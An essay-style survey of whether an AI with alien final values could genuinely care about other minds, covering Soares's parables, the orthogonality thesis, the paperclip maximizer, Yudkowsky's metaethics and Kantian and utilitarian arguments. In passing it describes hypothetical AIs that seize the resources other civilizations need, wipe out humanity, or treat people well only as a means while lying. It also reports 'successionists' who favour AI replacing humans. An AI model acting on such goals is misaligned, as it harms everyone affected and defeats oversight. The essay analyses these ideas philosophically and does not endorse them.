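# Whether an AI with alien values could be cosmopolitan by its own lights

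## The question and where it came from

In debates about advanced artificial intelligence, cosmopolitan concern means valuing, for its own sake, how things go for minds unlike one's own, including minds one finds strange. Alien values are final goals that differ greatly from human ones and did not come from human evolution and culture. The question is whether a machine could have both, caring about other minds as part of its own outlook without first becoming human-like. This question grew out of an exchange familiar to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend.

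The question usually comes up when somebody says that a powerful AI had better share human values, and somebody else asks why human values should have that privilege. AIs may have preferences too, the objection goes, and a future full of artificial minds living in ways no human would choose might be a good one, so insisting on human values looks like prejudice in favour of biological life. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligent AI, replied in a short online essay in 2023. He wrote that he would count it as a win if weird artificial and alien minds ended up filling the future with their own weird sorts of fun, which was a larger concession than his critics expected. He denied only that an AI would want such a future simply because it was intelligent. He argued that the wish for every kind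 of mind to flourish is "written in our hearts" and not in the universe itself.

Soares explained the point with ice cream. He likes vanilla better than chocolate, and he also wants everyone to have whatever ice cream they enjoy and alien minds to get their alien satisfactions. The first preference is narrow and the second is about as broad as a preference can be, but both belong to Soares and people like him, and the second's breadth gives a mind that lacks it no special reason to adopt it. He thinks the two sides have misunderstood each other. When he asks for an AI that shares the broad preference, people think he wants it to like vanilla. When they assure him that the AI will find good values by itself, he takes them to be predicting that it will automatically arrive at his own broad preference, which is a very particular one among all those a mind could have.

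In a parable from the same essay, humans reach the stars and meet the drones of an Ant Queen's Horde. The humans are delighted to have company. The drones reply that they would love to murder the humans, take their resources and lay eggs in their corpses, but the humans are too powerful, so they offer to trade instead. The humans grew up on stories in which frightening aliens turn out to respect all thinking life, and they ask whether the Horde isn't sentient. The drones say that the queen is, but they don't see how that is relevant. When the humans say that surely everything sentient comes to see that the wants of other sentient beings matter, the drones say no, "that's a you thing".

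This is weak evidence, and Soares said he was stating a position and would not spend long arguing for it. The parable describes, without contradiction, a mind that thinks, feels and bargains while caring nothing for anyone else. But a made-up story cannot establish how common such minds are or whether an AI that people trained would be one of them.

### Goals, intelligence and paperclips

The essay relies on the distinction between final and instrumental value. An agent gives something final value if it wants that thing for its own sake, and instrumental value if it wants the thing only as a means. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses survival as an example. People commonly want to stay alive for its own sake. A machine might put no final value on its survival and still protect itself, because it can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. The Horde's peace with the humans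 is likewise instrumental, and would end as soon as the humans grew weak. Cosmopolitan concern is a final value by definition, so good behaviour alone does not establish it, because an AI may treat people well only as a means, as the Horde does.

Bostrom's paper also named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard form, which is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His examples include a superintelligence whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows for some exceptions. A very dull mind may not have room for very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

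Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, defends a stronger version. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, he imagines an alien credibly offering us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble planning how to make a great many, and we would remember to eat in the meantime. If a mind can solve that problem for pay, he argues, a mind could also solve it because it wants paperclips, and it need not be twisted or defective. He contrasts this with views he calls "inevitablist", such as the belief that an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on the goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life.

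If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee cosmopolitan values. The thesis doesn't imply that cosmopolitan minds are rare, since it is a claim about which minds are possible, and Yudkowsky points out that the possible minds include nice ones. Bostrom says in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be possible without being easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for moving from the claim about possibility to a much stronger one, that we should expect almost no relation between how intelligent an AI is and what it wants. The criticism is fair when someone uses the thesis as a forecast. Bostrom did make a forecast of sorts, that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to give an AI than human-like ones. That is a separate claim about engineering, and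 he made it years before developers began to train general-purpose systems on enormous quantities of human writing.

The usual illustration of an agent with alien values is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has nothing against people, but it would treat an inhabited planet as material for paperclips. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the example, Yudkowsky first mentioned it on the mailing list of the extropians, an early transhumanist circle. Another version of the entry, *Paperclip maximizer*, says paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because paperclips stir no feelings, as curing cancer or winning a war would. Many readers took the example as a warning about careless instructions, in which a factory owner asks for paperclips and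 gets far too many. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a case where people give the AI a quite different goal, and its internal workings settle on one that looks arbitrary to any human. In that version nobody chooses the alien values, and the makers may have wanted something decent.

### Are the two sides disagreeing about values?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a critic who objects to "provincial human values" and describes a galaxy of agents who are nothing like us and take great interest in goals of their own. Yudkowsky replies that he has no objection to such a galaxy, which is what the future looks like if things go right. But he doubts it will come about unaided, because human values have many parts and losing one can ruin the rest. For example, a mind that wanted nearly everything people want but had no sense of boredom might find one excellent experience and replay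 it until the end of time. He argues that people who try to be cosmopolitan imagine strange worlds but unknowingly include sentience, novelty and discovery, which come from their own values and "do not emerge in all possible minds".

That last sentence is easy to accept, but it doesn't establish the essay's larger conclusion, that a future cut off from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. A value can be absent from many possible minds and still appear in most of the ones anybody is likely to build. The larger conclusion needs an account of how AIs acquire their goals, and in 2009 there was little evidence on which to base one.

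*Cosmopolitan value* gives the fullest answer to the charge of narrow-mindedness. It is an entry on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky helped set up to explain mathematics and AI alignment, and he last edited it in January 2017. The entry describes cosmopolitanism as a broad, welcoming view of beings and ways of life that seem strange at first, and presents it as a lesson from history. People have repeatedly met strangers whose customs they found repugnant or baffling, later accepted them as fellows, and looked back on the change as moral progress. A cosmopolitan accepts this lesson in advance and expects that beings nobody yet understands may have lives worth valuing. Such a person will naturally be suspicious of anyone who wants to decide what AIs should be allowed to care about.

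The entry replies that alignment researchers learnt the same lesson from the same science fiction. They would be happy with an intergalactic civilization of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways humans could not understand. The entry argues that a paperclip maximizer would not build such a civilization, and that anybody who truly understood the inside of its universe would be horrified. The two sides therefore disagree in their "empirical predictions" about what a paperclip maximizer would do, not about how widely to extend moral concern.

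This is a generous description of an opponent, and probably accurate for many of them. It also shifts the argument to a case the alignment researchers are bound to win, because hardly anyone wants a universe of paperclips. A critic can accept everything in the entry about the paperclip maximizer and still doubt that the AIs people actually build will resemble one. That is also a factual disagreement, but about a different fact, and the entry offers no evidence on it.

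The word "cosmopolitan" is much older than the debate about AI. In the fourth century BCE, when somebody asked the Cynic philosopher Diogenes where he came from, he called himself a *kosmopolitēs*, a citizen of the world. The Stoics developed this idea into a duty to help human beings as such, at home or abroad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), nearly every later version centers on the idea that all human beings belong, or could and should belong, to a single community, though Kant included all rational beings. The AI debate keeps this breadth but is mostly about what a mind cares for, and hardly at all about citizenship.

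### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. On a page titled *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, their answer begins "We do!" They name Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), who has asked whether it would really be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all, and has called it arrogant to think that our form should last forever. They also name Google co-founder Larry Page, who told Elon Musk that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. The New York Times reported that Page then called Musk a "specieist".

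Yudkowsky and Soares say that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and minds whose values are nothing like ours. They regard locking civilization into the values of twenty-first-century humans as dystopian. Yet they expect superintelligence to produce outcomes that are "horrifying from a cosmopolitan perspective", and they admit that this sounds almost like a contradiction, since cosmopolitans are supposed to respect value systems unlike their own. They answer that most possible minds are not cosmopolitan, and that such a mind with a head start would seize the resources any other civilization would need to exist. They compare the situation to the paradox of tolerance, the question of whether a tolerant society can tolerate those who would abolish tolerance. They might welcome a few aliens who cared nothing for variety or sentience into a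 diverse and well-guarded civilization of the far future, but they would not give such a mind absolute power.

The page reprints, with light edits, another parable from Soares's essay. Two engineers are talking while their AI trains. One doubts that it will be single-minded, and the other objects that humans would look single-minded to a maximizer of titanium cubes. The first replies that the AI's values will at least be complex, and complexity is something the first engineer values. The AI then destroys humanity and the neighbouring alien civilizations and fills the galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human figures act out drives left over from its training. The result is complex in the technical sense, because no two puppets speak the same lines. But there is no audience, because the AI never had feelings and long ago had itself taken apart. The story shows that goals can be rich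 and varied, and retain some traces of humanity, but still leave out every other mind.

The premise about "most possible minds" still needs support, because nobody knows how to count possible minds and developers do not pick one at random. They train systems on human writing, then train them further to behave in ways people like. Yudkowsky and Soares think this training will not prevent alien values, and their argument has to rest on the reasons they give for that elsewhere, since a count of possible minds cannot support it.

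Their opponents are also still active. In May 2026 Vox published *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, which opens at a New York symposium on building a "Worthy Successor" to the human race. The people there, whom the article calls "AI successionists," regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and think it could become our moral superior. For some of them, the disagreement may be about values after all, despite the hope expressed in the Arbital entry.

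### Three questions that people run together

Soares and Yudkowsky think an AI would almost certainly not have cosmopolitan concern unless someone deliberately put it there. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano finds it plausible that an AI would be at least somewhat kind anyway. He argued the matter with Soares in the comments under the 2023 essay, and the forum post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* describes that exchange as unresolved.

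Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, should agree that a mind with alien values could have such concern. The thesis permits almost any final goal, so it permits a mind that loves paperclips and also wishes every other mind well. Sceptics use the thesis to argue that an AI would not automatically be kind, and people often miss that it is also the simplest reason to think an alien cosmopolitan is possible.

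An AI might sincerely consider itself a friend to all minds and still do things to them that they would hate. Whether it would then count as cosmopolitan depends on whether we define the word by our standard or the AI's. In another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind can care a little about people in many ways, very few of which are good for people. Christiano thinks that ordinary respect for what others want would rule out the worst of them.

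## What it would mean to call an alien value system cosmopolitan

Whether an AI counts as cosmopolitan depends partly on what the word means, and philosophers have long argued over whether evaluative words carry over from one kind of mind to another. "Cosmopolitan" may name a particular human way of caring about others, which an alien either shares or lacks. Or it may name a role within an agent's goals, which quite different goals could fill. By analyzing language, we can work out what we would have to find in a mind to call it cosmopolitan, but not how often such minds arise.

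### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species that eats, mates and trades only so that it can build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. None of the sorters can say what makes a heap correct. They accept heaps of 23 and 29. A leader named Biko once declared 91 correct, and his followers built many such heaps, but over several centuries educated sorters came to reject 91 and the heaps were all scattered. Two countries later fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. The story never mentions prime numbers, but the correct heaps are the prime ones, and 91 is 7 × 13 while 1957 is 19 × 103. A reader who notices this understands correct heaps better than any sorter does.

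The sorters are about to build an AI. A few relativists among them warn that it might settle on heaps of 8. Everyone else finds this absurd, because cleverer creatures have always built better heaps. The sorters' nearest animal cousins manage only heaps of 2 or 3, and fish build none. A human reader can see the mistake, since a superintelligence would understand prime numbers perfectly but might still have no wish to build heaps. A commenter on the story said that an AI told to make "correct" heaps would work out what the sorters meant and do it better than they could. That is probably true, but the sorters would first have to give it that goal.

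Yudkowsky denies that the sorters are moral by their own lights. He says that they do what is "p-right", which is different from what is right, and that they and we could agree about every fact. Both sides could accept that a heap of 38 p-should become two heaps of 19, and that nobody should, in our sense, bother to split it. The sorters live by a theory of heaps and have no theory of morality, not even a mistaken one.

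### How "right" could stay fixed

This verdict relies on an idea from the philosophy of language. Saul Kripke called a term a rigid designator if it refers to the same thing in every situation we describe. "Emmanuel Macron" refers to the same man even in an imagined history in which he became a concert pianist, while "the president of France" refers to different people in different histories.

In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky treats "right" in much the same way. He imagines that somebody slips him a pill that makes him want to kill people. He might well kill them, but it would still be wrong, because he is using the word with the meaning it has for him now, before the pill. He explains this with a distinction between functions. We can treat "sexy" as a function with two inputs, an admirer and an object of admiration, so that the answer changes with the admirer. "Right", he says, takes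 only one input, the situation. The answer depends on whether the child lived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things, but not on the tastes of whoever is present. He also includes in the function the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. People use this function every day, though nobody could write all of it down.

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* develops the account by defining what is right as what a person's present way of deciding would arrive at with more knowledge, more time to weigh arguments, and better self-understanding and self-control. The entry compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. There can be six apples even though none carries a tag marked "6". People can miscount them, and a pill that makes you see seven doesn't add an apple. Similarly, people can be wrong about what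 is right, and can learn better, even though rightness isn't an extra part of the physical world. A paperclip maximizer does what is "clippy", and it doesn't disagree with us about what is right or what is clippy.

Arbital fixes the standard separately for each person at each moment, so a common human standard exists only if people's reflections would converge. Yudkowsky hopes they largely would among people with ordinary human brains, but that is a prediction about psychology. He also has little use for the term "rigid designation", though it fits his use of moral words well enough. In *By Which It May Be Judged* he writes that he cares about fairness, a logical entity that people could attach to any sound they liked, and not about the word "fair".

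Readers complained at the time that the theory is symmetrical. If the sorters' standard replaces the human one, every sentence remains true once "p-" is added to its moral terms, which looks like relativism. Yudkowsky accepts this but denies that it matters. When he calls humans better than pebble-sorters, he means "better", and the sorters' p-betterness gives him no reason to change his mind. His account of how someone can condemn a paperclip maximizer without expecting to persuade it is hard to fault. But it offers no neutral standard for comparing the two outlooks, which many people who call themselves cosmopolitan were hoping for.

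### From "right" to "cosmopolitan"

Arbital's entry on cosmopolitan value applies the same theory to "cosmopolitan". On this account, cosmopolitans should care about whatever we would come to value after such reflection, which might include an alien civilization that at first seems to contain almost nothing of value.

Arbital's account defines what deserves concern, but the question about AI is which agents have that concern. A galaxy of contented creatures who never thought about outsiders could deserve our concern without having any for others. To turn the account into a test for agents, we have to add that an AI is cosmopolitan if it values other minds in the way that we would endorse after enough reflection. "By its own lights" can then mean that the AI's concern is sincere, but not that the AI sets the standard.

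Rigid designation does not require this definition. It requires only that the word always refer to the same thing, and that thing can be a relation. "Loyal", for example, means the same whether it describes a spaniel, a bodyguard or a drone in the Ant Queen's Horde, because it refers to a relation between a follower and whoever the follower serves, and that relation can exist even in creatures whose cause we detest. In Yudkowsky's terms, a function with two inputs can be just as fixed as a function with one. If "cosmopolitan" is more like "loyal" than like "right", a pebble-sorter might qualify as cosmopolitan.

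### A definition by role

On a definition by role, an agent is cosmopolitan if it gives final weight to how things go for other minds, whatever else it wants. For an agent that adds up its goals, this becomes

U = (1 − e)·S + e·Σ w_i·g_i

Here U is the total the agent tries to maximize. S measures how well its other goals are going, for instance the state of the heaps at home. The letter i stands for each other mind or species in turn, and Σ means we add up their terms. S and every g_i run from 0 at worst to 1 at best, so that their scales are comparable.

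The amount, e, is the share, from 0 to 1, of the agent's total concern that goes to others. The weights w_i give the scope. They add up to 1, and any mind the agent ignores has a weight of 0. The interpretation, g_i, is the agent's own measure of how well things are going for i. S includes help that an agent gives only as a means, so the Horde in Soares's parable has an e of 0.

Even a small e can matter. Suppose an agent whose own projects are going perfectly could raise every other species from 0 to 1 by giving up a fraction c of S. It will do so if c is less than e/(1 − e), which means sacrificing up to about one per cent of its own projects when e is 0.01 and up to a quarter when e is 0.2. But this calculation assumes that g_i measures something the recipients would thank the agent for.

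The pebble-sorters now have two neighbouring species. The Squares think a heap is correct when the number of pebbles in it is a square, and the Evens think it is correct when that number is even. A missionary sorter wants every species to have prime heaps, so its g_i is the share of heaps in species i's land that are prime. An obliging sorter wants each species to have the heaps that species thinks correct, so its g_i is the share of heaps in species i's land that species i thinks correct. Both sorters have an e of 0.2 and give each neighbour a weight of 0.5. Both have spare pebbles, so S stays at 1 whatever they do abroad.

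| | Heaps of 23 for everyone | Heaps of 16 for the Squares, 10 for the Evens |
|---|---|---|
| Missionary sorter | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 |
| Obliging sorter | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |

The two sorters agree completely about amount and scope but rank the options in opposite orders. To the Squares, the missionary's generosity is worthless, and a more generous missionary would be worse because it would bury more of their land in primes.

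Whether the missionary is cosmopolitan depends on what it would do if the Squares died out. If it kept filling their empty land with heaps of 23, it was never acting for the Squares, and the term we wrote as concern for them was really part of S. If it stopped because the prime heaps were a gift and nobody was left to receive them, then it did care about the Squares but had a strange idea of what was good for them, as human missionaries sometimes have. Few people would want to live near such a sorter, but a definition by role has to count it as cosmopolitan.

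The definition also needs a restriction to exclude a torturer, who gives final weight to how things go for other minds but wants them to go badly. We must require that g_i increase with what is good for i, and "good for" is an evaluative expression, open to the same doubts as "right". Arbital argues that people who cannot define goodness still know enough to rule out "make as many paperclips as possible" as the whole of it. In the same way, we can rule out agony as a benefit without a theory of benefits.

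The obliging sorter has problems too. Suppose it had visited Biko's followers, who sincerely thought heaps of 91 were correct, though their descendants would scatter them. Should it build heaps of 91, or the heaps the Bikonians would want if they knew more arithmetic? Arbital gives an everyday version of this problem, in which a friend asks for orange juice, there is none in the refrigerator, and you bring lemonade because your friend would want that if they knew. That decision is much easier than overruling an entire civilization about the meaning of its life, even if the civilization will one day agree with you. A sorter that can measure well-being only in heaps also has no way to help humans, who don't think any heap correct, even if it gives us our full share of weight.

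Some kinds of concern don't fit the formula. A person who would never harm a stranger, but would never go out of their way to help one either, treats other people's interests as limits on what they may do, and no value of e describes that well. The formula only serves to keep three questions separate. The section "Thought experiments about alien ways of caring" discusses other cases that satisfy the formula but repel humans.

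### Disagreement on Moral Twin Earth

If "cosmopolitan" names a fixed human standard, people with a different standard are talking about something else when they use the word. The Moral Twin Earth thought experiment suggests that this gets moral language wrong. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised it in the early 1990s against philosophers who hold that moral facts are natural facts and that moral words refer to them through some causal connection. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that causal theories of reference look plausible for proper names and natural kinds, and reports that many philosophers think no view the thought experiment applies to has any hope of answering it.

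*Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a short philosophy blog post stating the argument, uses the property of maximizing happiness as its example. Suppose this property causally regulates our praise and blame. Then, on the causal theory, our word "right" refers to it. Now imagine a society very like ours in which some other property, perhaps conformity to certain duties, regulates praise and blame. On the same theory, their word "right" refers to that other property, so when we argue with them about whether to break a promise, each side is correct about its own subject and neither contradicts the other. But most people who consider the case feel that the two societies really disagree.

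Yudkowsky's theory is not causal, but it has the same consequence because it ties the word to the speaker's own standard. To run the test on "cosmopolitan", imagine twins who use the word just as we do, to praise people who look after strangers and to shame those who don't. On reflection, however, they would care most about strangers' honour, while we would care most about strangers' welfare. When a twin and a human argue over what to do for a boatload of refugees, they seem to be arguing about the same thing, how to treat strangers well. The definition by role explains this easily, since the two share a concept and differ over g_i.

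The best reply is David Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), which argues that the example is underdescribed and loses its intuitive force once the details are filled in. In the refugee case, we would want to know whether the twins would agree with us after hearing everything we could say. If they would, their standard was probably ours all along. If nothing could ever persuade them, we have less of a sense that they share a topic with us. Merli also proposes a way to keep the conflict even if the meanings differ. He would treat ordinary moral judgements as statements of natural fact, and the last "ought" before action as the expression of an attitude about what to do. Two people can then clash over what to do with the refugees even if neither has said anything the other denies.

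That proposal suits Yudkowsky's view, because humans and a paperclip maximizer would certainly be in conflict over the use of the Earth, whatever they meant by their words. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the original intuitions against Jorn Sonderholm's attempt to debunk them. Even if those intuitions are reliable, they concern people who resemble us in nearly every way. Hardly anyone feels that they disagree with the pebble-sorters about morality. So the thought experiment is fair evidence that "cosmopolitan" applies to outlooks close to ours, but poor evidence about how far beyond them it applies.

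### Choosing between concepts

The philosopher Matti Eklund raised a harder problem in his book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). He imagines a community whose words "good", "right" and "ought" play the same role in deliberation as ours but apply to different things. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, restates the problem for someone who has both sets of concepts. This person might know that she ought to do one thing and that she ought* to do another, where "ought*" is an alternative concept much like "ought". If she asks which concept she ought to follow, she is already using one of them, and if she asks which she ought* to follow, she is using the other.

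His target is what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. Ardent realists want to say that a bad person with bad desires is getting something wrong, and not only by our standards. The missionary sorter shows why this is difficult. Let "cosmopolitan*" mean "inclined to bring prime heaps to everyone". At our best we are cosmopolitan but not cosmopolitan*, and the sorter is the reverse. We say that it ought to change, and it answers that we ought* to, using its own counterpart of "ought". Unless something outside both vocabularies favours one of them, our definition of "cosmopolitan" has no better standing than the sorter's.

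Eklund suggests, on the ardent realist's behalf, that a concept's role might determine its reference, so that any concept with the deliberative role of "ought" would refer to the same thing whoever used it. An alien with such a concept could then have false beliefs about the content it shared with us, but could not attach a different content to the concept. This would help anyone who hopes to argue with an AI. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that such a theory does nothing to secure ardent realism, and that an ardent realist can meet Eklund's main challenge without it.

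We can choose a concept of "cosmopolitan" to suit the question we need to answer, because people don't settle what to do by asking what is cosmopolitan, as they do by asking what they ought to do. Someone deciding whether to hand an AI control of a planet needs to know what will happen to the minds living there, and the human standard bears directly on that. Someone who wants to know whether concern for others ever arises without a human-like history will learn more by asking whether an AI fills the role, because the human standard would exclude most of the interesting cases from the start. It would be a mistake to trust an AI as though it met the human standard after establishing only that it fills the role.

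### Whether an outsider could follow the word

So far it has seemed that we could describe g_i from outside and then look for it in any mind, but John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) gives a reason to doubt this. McDowell suggested that the things a community calls brave or kind may have nothing in common that anyone could state in neutral terms, and may seem to belong together only to somebody who sees the point of admiring them. An outsider who didn't see the point could memorize the old cases but would misapply the words to new ones. McDowell therefore doubted what many philosophers had assumed, that an evaluative word can always be separated into a description of some feature in the world and an attitude towards it. If it could, an outsider could learn the description without sharing the attitude and still apply the word correctly to new cases.

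If McDowell is right, the definition by role is less neutral than it looks, because applying "how things go for other minds" to a new case requires the right sensibility. An AI without that sensibility could learn a long list of human kindnesses and still, in good faith, do something terrible in a situation not on the list. We would have the same difficulty applying the AI's words to new cases. McDowell's argument therefore favours the fixed human standard. It also gives that standard a foundation that Yudkowsky's computation lacks, because it explains why nobody can write the standard down.

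But the pebble-sorters are a counterexample to any general version of the claim. Readers who care nothing for heaps can follow the word "correct" better than the sorters can, because a simple pattern lies behind it. Whether kindness also has a pattern that an outsider could learn, however complicated, is a factual question, and McDowell's paper does not settle it by argument alone. His argument also doesn't require an outsider to agree fully with the community. The outsider may only have to imagine the community's point of view, as an anthropologist does with a taboo. An AI that applied "kind" to new cases as well as people do would have done this, but it would not necessarily be kind, since a skilled torturer also has to know what hurts.

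### Whether values could be very alien at all

Donald Davidson's work raises a problem for the idea of alien values. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) and earlier papers on interpretation, he asked how we could understand a speaker from scratch, given only what the speaker says and does and the circumstances. He argued that we must assume most of the speaker's beliefs are true and coherent, because otherwise any noise could mean anything. He called this the principle of charity and held that interpretation is impossible without it. If we cannot find a creature mostly right by our own standards, we have no grounds for saying that it has beliefs at all. In later papers he extended the argument to values.

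The strongest version of this view would make the question about AI easy. Any machine that we could recognize as valuing things would have to share much of our outlook, and what seemed to be a thoroughly alien value system would be something we had failed to translate. Yudkowsky's story fits this view surprisingly well. The sorters argue, feel regret, make art and stop a war when they see a good argument, and we understand them because so much of their life resembles ours.

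However, interpretation mostly requires charity about an agent's factual beliefs and reasoning. A paperclip maximizer would be very easy to interpret. If we credit it with true beliefs, sound planning and one odd goal, everything it does makes sense, including its lies. It would agree with us about steel, gravity and human psychology, which is all the common ground Davidson's argument requires, while sharing hardly any of our views about what is worth wanting. Some shared values may be unavoidable, such as valuing accurate beliefs, but an agent can value accurate beliefs purely as a means to its other goals.

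Charitable interpretation can also mislead. An interpreter who expects an alien to be sensible by human standards will choose the translation that makes it sound most sensible. The humans in Soares's parable did this when they assumed that the Horde must care about sentience, and they might not have discovered their mistake if the drones had been less frank.

### Three readings of "by its own lights"

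An AI could be cosmopolitan by its own lights because it shares our concept of cosmopolitanism, with the same content. Such an AI values other minds in the way we would endorse on reflection, and does so from its own motives, whether or not anybody is watching. Its other goals could be arbitrarily strange. It might spend most of its time on prime heaps and still want the Squares to flourish as Squares. Yudkowsky's theory and the orthogonality thesis both allow for such a mind, but its values are only partly alien. Soares is referring to this kind of concern for others when he says that an AI does not get cosmopolitan values automatically.

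The AI could instead have a concept of cosmopolitanism that plays the same role as ours but has different content. It would care about other minds for their own sake, but differ from us over how much they matter, which of them count or what is good for them. This description fits both the missionary and the obliging sorter, so it covers AIs we could live beside very happily as well as AIs we would have to fight. It is also enough for Christiano's hope that an AI might be slightly kind, provided that the AI's idea of what is good for people stays close to what they want. The phrase "by its own lights" is most natural on this reading, because the AI supplies part of the standard.

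Or the AI might have a different concept that we are mistranslating. Suppose the pebble-sorters have a word of high praise for anyone who cares about heaps everywhere, whichever species built them. One sorter earns it by crossing interstellar space to save a foreign heap of 29 from a flood. A human translator notices that sorters who earn the word reject prejudice, ignore borders and make sacrifices for the works of strangers, and translates it as "cosmopolitan". In the formula, this sorter's e is 0 and its S covers the whole universe. It would have made the same journey if the builders had been dead for a million years, and it would have harmed living builders if they had stood in the way of a larger heap.

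Asking the AI which of these it is would tell us little, because a system that learned to speak from human writing would use our word in every case. Its choices would be better evidence, especially when what is good for the heaps differs from what is good for their builders. The section "Tests that could tell the descriptions apart" covers how to measure those choices.

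## Arguments that reasoning alone leads to concern for others

Some philosophers have long argued that indifference to others is a mistake in reasoning. If they are right, a machine with no human ancestors and no upbringing could come to care about other minds just by thinking clearly.

Bostrom worded the orthogonality thesis with this tradition in mind. The thesis is about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think a fully rational agent must meet further standards. He argues that even if objective moral facts exist, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, a machine could still plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them. So an argument from reason has to show that anything able to plan that well would also come to care, not just that an uncaring agent is irrational in some demanding sense.

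### Valuing one's own ends

Christine Korsgaard gave the best-known modern version of Kant's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argues that a self-conscious agent needs reasons to act because it can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. People find their reasons in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, teacher or citizen. They can give up particular identities, but someone with none would have no reason to do anything. People need some practical identity because they are reflective agents, so Korsgaard concludes that anyone who acts for a reason must value their own nature as a reflective agent. Kantians call this nature "humanity", though an alien could have it too.

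Korsgaard moves from valuing one's own humanity to valuing that of others by borrowing from Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. She argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot belong to one person alone, so if a person's humanity gives that person reasons, it gives everyone else reasons too.

A paperclip maximizer would not accept even the early steps of Korsgaard's argument. It doesn't think its choice is what makes paperclips matter, and it need not value itself, since it would let a machine that makes more paperclips take it apart for wire. Korsgaard could reply that something which never asks whether its goal is worth pursuing does not act for reasons. She may be right, but then her argument doesn't apply to the maximizer, which can still take over the planet. The step from valuing oneself to valuing others is doubtful even for humans. A passenger can understand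 why somebody else wants the last seat on a train without taking that as a reason to let them have it.

Allan Gibbard objected that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wants to maximize the suffering in the world, seems possible. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, cites this objection and decides not to rely on Korsgaard's argument. Sharon Street calls such figures ideally coherent eccentrics. Street agrees with Korsgaard that value depends on the outlook of agents who value things, but denies that having an outlook commits an agent to any particular values. In a 2009 paper, Street argues that the eccentrics seem irrational mainly because we picture them as odd humans. A human Caligula would have other attachments that conflicted with his goal. A being whose every wish fitted the goal would be more like a visitor from another planet, and it is hard to say what mistake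 it would be making. This is a good reply to anyone hoping to find a contradiction in Caligula's values, although a coherent Caligula is easier to imagine in outline than to describe in full.

If Korsgaard's argument succeeded, an AI could not coerce or deceive other rational agents for its own purposes, which would rule out most of the catastrophes people fear. But it might have no duties to animals such as dogs, which Kant thought people should treat kindly because cruelty to animals makes people more callous towards one another. A superintelligence might even decide that it has duties only to beings capable of a kind of reflection that no human can manage, and so conclude that it owes us nothing either.

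In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard rejects Kant's view of animals. She argues that when we take our ends to be good, we do so as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and that other animals are such creatures too. This extends the argument to animals but makes it harder to apply to AI, because a machine for which nothing is good or bad would have nothing to generalize from. The philosopher Rajakishore Nath thinks Kantian machines are not feasible, because duty in Kant's sense requires free will and the human pursuit of happiness. The happiness requirement seems too strict, since Kant also described a holy will that does right without having to overcome contrary wishes.

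### The point of view of the universe

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. He also held that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just at one part of it. He concluded that each of us should give the good of others as much weight as our own.

Sidgwick did not think this settled the matter, because he found egoism reasonable too. In a passage that Petersen quotes, he wrote that "the distinction between any one individual and any other is real and fundamental". He could not see how to prove that people should disregard this distinction when deciding what to aim at, and he left unresolved a conflict within practical reason between egoism and concern for others.

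Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014) that impartial concern for others is better supported than egoism. Natural selection would have made our ancestors feel that their own survival was especially important whether or not it was, so the feeling is poor evidence for egoism. But natural selection would not have favored the belief that a stranger's good counts as much as one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer infer that people reached this belief by reasoning, much as they reached higher mathematics.

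Refuting egoism does not show that reasoning would lead an AI to care about others, because the AI may not be an egoist. A paperclip maximizer, for example, can agree that its own good is no more important than anyone else's, because it attaches no importance to either. Sidgwick would need the further premise that well-being matters, which few of his human readers would have disputed. The evolutionary argument also works badly for AI. If an AI trained on human writing said that impartial benevolence was self-evident, we could explain this without supposing that the claim was true, because the AI would have encountered it in the work of writers such as Singer.

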